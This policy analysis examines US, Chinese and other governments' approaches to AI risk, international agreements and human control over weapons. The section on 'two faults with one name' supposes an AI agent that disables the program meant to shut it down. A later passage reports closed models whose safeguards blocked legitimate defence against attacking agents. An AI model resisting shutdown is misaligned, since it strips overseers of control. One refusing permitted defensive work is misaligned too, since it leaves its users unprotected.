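The Biden administration founded the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its staff tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI for abilities that might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites the line as an example of a change in framing, which it considers the second Trump administration's most notable change so far. Within days of the speech,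 Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

The centre's testing work changed less than its name. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as "the rebranded U.S. AISI", and Lutnick's announcement kept its agreements with AI developers and its work on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. He also told it to look for back doors and covert influence in foreign models, which is plainly a security task. Fairness and other social harms were dropped, and Lutnick did not name loss of control among the dangers. But in its AI Action Plan, published a month later, the White House still called for research into making AI systems easier to understand and control, which scientists do under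 the name of safety.

Vance had mocked people for worrying too much about safety. Trump went further and denied the danger itself. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He compared the warnings with those about climate change, and he ridiculed the idea of robots marching into cities in a post that RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes at length. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

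In the same series of posts, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He was therefore rejecting the danger of an AI system beyond human control while claiming the right to restrain a company. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the day of the White House talks with Xi, Trump wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. The remark fits this position, since prosecutors can charge a hacker or an executive but cannot deter a malfunctioning model.

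Ten days later Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) presented Clayton as the task force's leader, while Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that he would lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. An intelligence director mainly deals with foreign threats, and the commission pursues companies that deceive their customers. The leaders therefore represented security and consumer protection, and neither came from an agency that deals mainly with technical failure.

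The task force was to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. This broad consultation was announced less than three weeks after the "hoax" posts, even though Trump had said the danger did not exist. That suggests American policy has changed less than American vocabulary, although the announcement is poor evidence of what the task force will do.

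### What comparisons of documents can show

Siddiqui and colleagues looked past official vocabulary for common ground between China and the United States. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, government guidance, company white papers and technical reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American. They assigned these to categories of risk and governance, using a scheme adapted from a Georgetown archive of AI policy. Two authors then independently rated how far the two countries agreed in each category, and discussed their differences until they reached a common rating.

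They rated the overlap on risks as follows:

- **Strong:** lack of transparency for users, and poor reliability.
- **Moderate:** lack of robustness, bias, systems that nobody can explain, dangerous capabilities, and weak cybersecurity.
- **Weak:** privacy.

"Dangerous capabilities" is the category closest to catastrophic risk, and includes help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass persuasion and a model's ability to copy itself. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models evading human control, but far more discussion of it in American documents.

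The American and Chinese passages come from a different mix of sources. Government executive bodies supplied 161 of the 189 American passages (85 per cent), many of them from Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48 per cent). Differences between the two sets may therefore be differences between officials and firms. The study also gives no statistic for how often the coders disagreed before they discussed their ratings, so readers cannot judge how much the ratings depend on who made them. Excluding international declarations is a strength, because the remaining passages show what each side tells its own public rather than what it signs abroad.

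A simple word count would have been worse than coding passages by subject, because *anquan* appears seven times in the Third Plenum's paragraph on emergencies and only one of those uses is about AI. Coding by subject has a different problem, because the categories come from an English-language scheme that already separates cybersecurity from dangerous capabilities.

How often a risk is mentioned is also a poor measure of its priority or of how long concern about it lasts. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of its generative AI standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. A researcher counting mentions would get a different result depending on when they looked, and neither result would show why the drafters changed their minds.

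### Two faults with one name

Suppose a Chinese company finds that one of its chatbots has written a speech calling for an end to one-party rule, and that another model, working as an agent, has altered the program that would have shut it down. A Chinese regulator could record both as *anquan* failures. An American engineer would probably call only the second a safety failure, and might see nothing wrong with the first.

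*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which compiled statements by scientists and policymakers, found warnings about loss of control in both the United States and China. It noted that Chinese discussions of safety, unlike American ones, also covered "content that violates Socialist values".

In English, "safety" can apply to speech too. American social media companies have "trust and safety" teams that remove harassment and terrorist propaganda. But those teams mainly act to protect users and other people, whereas a ban on questioning one-party rule protects the state's authority.

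The two faults need different fixes. A filter can block the speech, but an agent that follows every speech rule might still disable its off switch. To prevent that, engineers have to test how the agent behaves when someone tries to stop it, and put the switch where the agent cannot interfere with it. American and Chinese specialists could work on this together without agreeing about political speech. But because both systems disobeyed, a Chinese official accustomed to the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" may see one problem of control where an American sees two unrelated problems.

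Translation can add to the confusion. "AI safety" now recalls the worrying that Vance mocked, so a Chinese delegation that wants to be heard in Washington might prefer the translation "AI security". That term would suit a proposal about hackers, but in a proposal about an AI agent that misbehaves, it would wrongly suggest that an adversary was responsible.

Even where both countries would call something a failure, they may be testing for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute had tested models for information on hazardous chemicals as part of "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. The institute later moved these tests under "bottom lines" or "red lines". Under Biden's order, American officials asked how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than what that person could already find on the internet.

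A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents passes both tests. One that quotes a paragraph from a school chemistry book might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one, because the content is forbidden but adds nothing new. A model that solves a series of innocent-looking laboratory problems for someone building a weapon could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one, because no single answer would contain anything for a content filter to catch.

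## Leadership, development, rights and sovereignty as aims of AI policy

Governments weigh warnings about AI against what they already want from the technology. Officials who want their country to lead in AI will readily listen to a warning that spies could steal a powerful model, because the remedy is to guard the model, but they will resist a call for every laboratory to slow down. Officials in a country with hardly any AI industry may suspect that safety rules written elsewhere will keep their country from ever leading.

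### The United States: leadership

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". In it, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In their signed introduction, Kratsios, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks compared the contest to the space race and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. On this view, a treaty that set standards in advance would give up part of what the winner stands to gain.

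The same aim explains the administration's dislike of regulation. The plan directed federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. It also instructed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its framework for managing AI risk.

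The plan still addresses other dangers. Kratsios, Rubio and Sacks wanted the government to prevent the misuse and theft of advanced AI and to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The plan also covers biosecurity and research on controlling AI. Its chapter on testing the most advanced models for national security risks is in the part on diplomacy, next to export controls. The administration therefore accepted warnings about AI where the remedy protected American industry or at least did not restrict it.

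The plan took a hostile approach to international bodies but did not call for the US to leave them all. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes its complaints about "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and its advice to use America's position in those bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, saw no diplomatic agenda in the plan beyond opposing China's.

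Trump took this position to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the industrial revolution. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) also quotes him as saying of AI that "we have to be careful". Earlier that day, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and asked the leading countries to share information about new dangers, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil had called for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

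Not all American companies shared Trump's view. The next day Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted that Amodei's request for a global alert system resembled the notification mechanism Bessent had just offered China, and concluded that the administration's public position and private diplomacy did not fully match. The two are easier to reconcile if the administration's objection is to foreign authority. A channel between two governments gives no international body power over an American company, whereas Amodei also wanted governments to verify one another's commitments.

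Two months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on the wording of his next sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", and *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu, translates the phrase the same way. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation".

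A president who opposes "robust" regulation has ruled out much more than one who opposes "globalist" regulation, who can still accept strong American rules or a bargain with Beijing. "Globalist" fits the September speech better. It also fits Bessent's account of an understanding with Xi on military AI, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

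### China: development together with security

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that anyone supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country. It opposes "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies. It also asks governments to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

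Roytburg observed in her report that Xi's remark about human control at the White House in September 2026 closely echoed speeches made to the Security Council the day before. But Xi's government had been using almost the same words for three years, so he had no need to borrow them.

China's longer statement of its aims, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), came three days after the American plan. Most of its thirteen points are about spreading the technology: computing power, data, open-source software, clean energy, and uses in farming, schools and hospitals. The tenth point is mostly about safety. It proposes risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats and an emergency response. The plan calls for keeping AI controllable and preventing its misuse, but it does not mention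 loss of control as a danger in its own right. Xi went further a year later, when he spoke of forestalling loss of control.

The twelfth point, on helping poorer countries build their capacity, includes platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. A developing country could then get safety testing as part of a package of laboratories, training and data. Beijing usually addresses risk this way, presenting safety as something that comes with access to AI and objecting when another government cites safety as a reason to restrict access.

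Basu is suspicious of the effort. He argues that China wants global rules that reflect its own authoritarian ones, and that a Chinese language model might censor talk of a right to protest wherever people use it. The risk is real, but it doesn't show that the offer of help is insincere, and a government may accept the help without adopting China's politics. Basu reports that developing countries use Chinese AI selectively and have not adopted Beijing's vision wholesale.

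Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same Shanghai conference in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. No major Western democracy joined. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

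WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's reports on the signing gave no budget, staff or starting date. Xi separately promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, a more definite offer than anything announced for WAICO itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarised a closed discussion among policy experts a week after the signing. Speakers thought WAICO was more about appearances than commitments, and some said that China had so far helped other countries mostly by releasing open models.

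The 29 signatories make up about 15 per cent of the UN's members, a modest start for a body meant to serve all humanity. Only two months earlier, however, Basu had written that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions at all. It is unclear how WAICO fits with China's view of the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI, since China Economic Review describes the new organisation as outside the UN system. Basu guesses that China will use WAICO to prepare common positions and then take them to the UN.

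### Rights in Europe, access in India, sovereignty in Russia

The European Union's main text on AI is a law, the AI Act of 2024. Its stated aims, in Article 1, are to improve the single market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Legislators therefore started from harms to particular people. They banned most emotion recognition at work and the scoring of citizens by their social behaviour, and they set strict requirements for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

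A law built this way has trouble with catastrophes, which may have no identifiable victim until it is too late, so European legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The preamble gives examples that an American safety researcher would recognise, such as help with biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and control problems when a model does not follow human intent. The EU has therefore written catastrophic risk into binding law, although it started from rights. Competition affects Europe too. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues noted.

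India's government published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. One of the seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks, along with deepfakes, discrimination and threats to national security, but the government worries more that Indians will be left out. It wants cheap computing power, models that work in Indian languages, and services that reach people who have never had them.

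Pakistan made the argument more sharply at the Security Council in September 2026. Its foreign minister wanted humans to keep judgment and control over AI, but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a reference to American export controls on chips, or to rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, gave the council a practical argument for access. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company that summer, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

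Russia's national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved by decree in 2019 and revised in 2024, makes "technological sovereignty" a basic principle. This means that Russia should be sufficiently independent in AI, mainly by using Russian technology. Under the strategy's safety principle, AI must not be used to harm people deliberately, and developers should reduce its other bad effects. A government that seeks technological sovereignty sees dependence on foreign AI as a danger in itself, and it could see international inspection as another form of dependence. WAICO, whose founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, requires much less of Russia than inspection would.

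Chinese officials also talk about sovereignty, but in a broader sense. A Chinese plan on AI ethics from July 2026, described in CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), calls on each country to govern AI in a way that suits its own circumstances. This position protects Beijing from foreign criticism and appeals to governments that want neither American nor Chinese rules.

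### Two UN resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The resolution was about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and the quoted wording is close to the title of Biden's October 2023 executive order. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it.

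| | American-led, March 2024 | Chinese-led, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Trustworthy AI that serves development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Distinctive demand | Governments should not use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Catastrophic risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
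| Adoption | By consensus | By consensus |

The General Assembly adopts a resolution by consensus when nobody asks for a vote, even if some governments are unenthusiastic. Neither resolution is legally binding, and both leave out military AI, the subject on which the great powers had most to lose. Both drafters also tied AI to the UN's development goals, which every member had endorsed in 2015, so a government that opposed either text would have seemed to oppose help for poor countries.

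The distinctive demands were mild enough to be accepted. The American text left each government to judge its own compliance with human rights law. A Chinese diplomat could read "non-discriminatory" as a criticism of American chip controls, while an American could read it as ordinary free-trade language. This constructive ambiguity was easy to accept because no one had to act on the phrase.

China's resolution did have a lasting result. China and Zambia now chair a group of friends of AI capacity-building, which includes about eighty countries and UN bodies, according to Basu. The group counts as a working body on the five-level scale, though its work is seminars and training. The American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" has also lasted. It outlived Biden's order, and the UN was still using it as the name of a discussion theme in July 2026.

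### Paris and New Delhi

France held the next large summit in Paris in February 2025 and moved the emphasis from safety to jobs, energy and public benefit. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The American and British governments stayed out of the statement for different reasons. Vance used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation. Britain wanted the statement to say more about danger. A government spokesperson said that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security.

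India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Close to ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. The declaration is mainly about sharing AI's benefits. Its practical measures, such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a shared collection of tools for trustworthy AI, are voluntary, and it contains favourable language about voluntary measures led by industry.

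The United States endorsed the declaration while keeping its earlier position. Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, wanted the world to use the "American AI stack", meaning American chips, models and applications. Both views were compatible with signing because the declaration created no authority and a wider market for AI is also a market for American companies.

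### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. It was the first international forum on AI to bring together all 193 member states, and companies, researchers and campaigners also attended. The organisers had gathered views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

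The concentration of computing power helps to explain the governments' ranking. The UN's new scientific panel on AI estimated in its first report that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for the other 191 UN members. Most countries therefore could not build a dangerous frontier model, and their voters are more likely to ask ministers why local hospitals have no AI than to ask about the risks of such models.

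The ranking is limited evidence because respondents chose whether to take part, and it doesn't show how much they care about what they put second. Capacity and safety can also overlap. For example, a health ministry that wants engineers who can test a diagnostic system is asking for both. Still, researchers and campaigners put safety first in the same consultation, so governments' different answer probably reflects different responsibilities.

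The panel, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, gave the governments reason to worry about safety. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It warned that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on. The panel made no policy recommendations because its members thought doing so would politicise their work.

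The United States and China approached the Geneva meeting differently. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. China was due to found its own organisation in Shanghai ten days later. The European Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The UN has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

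### Does leaving out catastrophe win signatures?

One simple account, suggested by the summits since 2023, is that governments reach wide agreement by leaving out catastrophic risk. On this account, a warning of catastrophe implies a remedy, usually some limit on building or spreading AI. Leading countries dislike such limits because they would have to slow down, and others dislike them because they might never catch up. Since each government decides for itself whether to sign, a host who wants many signatures will write about development, which almost nobody objects to.

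Consensus is harder to reach among more governments. If each government independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a sentence, the chance that all would accept it would be about 75 per cent among 28 governments and about 14 per cent among 193. Governments follow their allies, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but a drafter at the UN still has good reason to remove anything that even a few members dislike.

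The best evidence for this account is the American resolution of March 2024. Less than five months earlier, the same administration had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of catastrophic harm, but it left that warning out of the resolution it wrote for the whole General Assembly. The evidence would be stronger if negotiators had removed the warning from an early draft, because it may always have been outside the scope of a resolution about sustainable development.

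Bletchley is a poor test. Its declaration has far fewer signatures than the New Delhi text because Britain invited few countries, and every country that attended signed.

The Paris summit is evidence against the view that leaving out catastrophic risk always attracts support. The French hosts produced a declaration with almost nothing about catastrophe, and the United States and Britain, which had both signed at Bletchley, declined to sign it. Britain declined partly because the text contained too little about security. Both governments later signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no more alarming than the Paris one, so silence about catastrophe cannot explain why they rejected one and accepted the other.

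The burden a text would place on governments explains these cases better. Bletchley's signatories named an alarming danger but accepted no obligation. In Paris, the new American administration saw a step towards regulation it had promised to resist. In New Delhi, it got a voluntary, industry-friendly text. The November 2025 APEC pact on AI (Dawn, 2025) also fits, since the United States and China both accepted it in a forum devoted to trade and growth.

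Even so, appeals to development do not always bring rivals together. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains. The following month, WAICO's 29 members agreed to a text in favour of development. Both texts promise the benefits of AI, but neither the United States nor China joined the other's. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July, which fits Zhang's view of what governments outside the rivalry want.

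Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised did not expect the General Assembly to achieve much that September unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open models or reporting AI risks in finance. Both examples are narrower than anything in the New Delhi declaration and would require action.

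## Human control over weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the one specific limit on AI that the American and Chinese presidents have jointly affirmed. Both governments have since applied the phrase "human control" to much more than nuclear weapons, and neither has explained how much control it means.

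### How much control

Officials can call four different arrangements human control, although a person chooses whom to kill in only one of them. A missile battery guarding an airfield could operate under any of the four. In the first, the crew picks each target and gives the order to fire. In the second, software picks the targets and fires after a countdown unless someone stops it. In the third, a supervisor sets the area and hours of operation and can switch the battery off, but does not see each target in time to judge it. In the fourth, the battery runs with nobody watching, and the government that put it there accepts responsibility for whatever it hits.

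Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have argued for years about human control over these weapons. Campaigners want "meaningful human control". Negotiators have also used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". One delegation wanted to ban any system that allows for neither, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

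The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States holds that commanders can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Critics reply that a commander who approves an attack on a road at dawn cannot know whether a school bus will be on it at noon.

### Why the phrase suits both systems

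The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Mao Zedong's rule that the Party commands the gun is still doctrine. A weapon that chose its own targets would break this rule because nobody would command it, so for a Chinese official, "human control" protects the chain of command under the Party's leader.

In the United States the president is commander in chief, and only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. American lawyers also argue that someone must be held responsible for an unlawful killing, and a court-martial cannot try a program. The latest declaration from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, likewise places legal and ethical responsibility on states and individuals "rather than machines and algorithms" (REAIM 2026).

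This rule comes closer to an overlapping consensus than anything in the September 2026 lists, because each side can defend it from its own principles. A less flattering explanation for the agreement is that no ruler wants weapons that might act against orders. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if one country's automated defences began to react faster than the other's officers could, because keeping the rule would then put the slower country at a disadvantage.

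Neither reason has much to do with protecting the people the weapons are used against, because an army with perfect control of a weapon can still use it to destroy a hospital.

### The Lima sentence

In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, and Britain and France made similar commitments. At Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to talk about AI but reached no agreement on nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, asked China and Russia to make similar commitments to those of the three Western powers. Fox News quotes him as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI."

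China did not respond in public. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva twelve days later, but probably did not discuss nuclear command there, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. In July, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

In September 2024, China declined to sign the declaration produced at the REAIM summit in Seoul, which included a clause on human control over nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* noted that the White House had already disclosed China's refusal to make such a commitment. In October, Biden wrote the American rule on human control over nuclear weapons into a national security memorandum.

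On 16 November, the two presidents affirmed the nuclear principle in Lima. The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with two accounts that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued the next morning in Beijing. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is the formal readout, and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) came from the ministry's spokesperson.

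| | White House | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese spokesperson, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same words | The same words |
| Other military AI | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
| AI in general | "address the risks of AI systems" and improve safety | More cooperation, and "AI for good for all" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |

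The formal Chinese readout left out both military AI and the risks of AI in general, but the spokesperson mentioned both three and a half hours later. The negotiators had probably agreed on the whole passage, and someone in Beijing then shortened it. So the absence of a sentence from a Chinese readout is weak evidence that China rejected it.

The original Chinese, in a dispatch by the Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, is 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that governments should keep to their decision that humans control the use of such weapons. The second reading could cover what happens after the order to use the weapons as well as the order itself, but China's official English version supports the first, narrower reading.

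Under the narrower reading of the Lima sentence, a government could use software instead of people to assess missile warnings, as long as its leader still made the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet computer showed five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If software replaced an officer like Petrov, the leader might have little time to doubt its assessment. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

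The signatories of the Seoul declaration promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions" critical to informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. Those actions include reading the warnings, which was Petrov's job. The sentence the presidents agreed on in Lima has no such clause. The presidents also did not define human control, provide for any inspection or set up a body to continue the work.

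Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the agreement the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build on (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He saw no imminent danger that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he had no assurance that Trump would keep to the agreement.

China refused the Seoul declaration but accepted the Lima sentence only two months later, so the wording may have mattered. China was building up its early-warning system at the time, and the Seoul clause would have applied to that system while the Lima sentence did not. But the Seoul declaration was also a long document for dozens of countries, whereas the Lima sentence was a single line agreed between two leaders, one of whom was about to leave office. Participants in unofficial expert talks have also claimed some credit for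 helping to prepare for the agreement. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position, he replied only that the agreement had not existed at Woodside and now did. The narrower wording very likely helped, though no one outside the negotiations can tell whether China would also have refused the broader wording if Biden had proposed it.

Neither country has since taken the principle further at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. All the nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

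### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

The Beijing summit in May produced an agreement to hold talks on AI. At the White House in September, Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese readout that Stan quotes. Chinese officials attributed the sentence to Xi alone, and it was about AI in general. They recorded Trump as saying that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. The White House had not published a readout by the next morning.

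The November meeting in Shenzhen produced two American claims of agreement. In one, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, "guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a ban.

Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report of the interview, in which he described the understanding in three ways:

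- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Suppose a general orders an offensive, and two thousand drones then choose their own targets for a week. The operation satisfies the last version because a human launched it. It probably violates the middle version, unless the individual attacks are too small to count as "major". The first version would require some human involvement in every attack, but "involved" could mean receiving a report afterwards, and under that wording the machine makes the decision.

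China's readout does not confirm any of the three. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This statement is again Xi's own and does not mention the military. Xinhua's longer Chinese version says in a separate paragraph that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". In that version, Trump includes super intelligence in a list of fields for cooperation, after farm products and energy.

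The grammar matters because Chinese officials had used a different form in Lima, where "the two Presidents" stressed the nuclear principle together. Still, Xinhua published the Shenzhen readout the day before Bessent's interview, so it was not a reply to him. The Lima meeting also showed that a Chinese readout can leave out something both sides accept.

At talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week, the American delegation said Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over such weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. "Discussed" is weaker than Bessent's "agreed". The delegates may have been more careful than Bessent, or seen that an announced agreement would make it harder to oppose a treaty.

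### Weapons that China would ban

China offered a definition of lethal autonomous weapons to the UN talks in 2018, and in a 2022 paper it used the same five features to describe the weapons it finds "unacceptable". Such a weapon is lethal, works without any human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns as it operates in ways that exceed human expectations.

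China presents these features as a set, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the category. A drone that hunts people on its own for hours is acceptable if an operator can call it back and it can tell a soldier from a farmer. The American definition is much wider. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. But the Pentagon defines such weapons so that it can review them, and does not forbid them.

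Major powers might accept a ban as narrow as the one China proposes. But hardly any general would want a weapon that nobody can stop, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so China could support a treaty on these terms and give up very little. In 2018 its delegation also said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. A group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. A year earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025). By November the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against (Edwards 2026, *US will say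 "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November did not start treaty negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal talks all week, while the United States proposed five more years of discussion about voluntary guidelines. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that early on Saturday morning the delegates agreed on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument and report back in 2028, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

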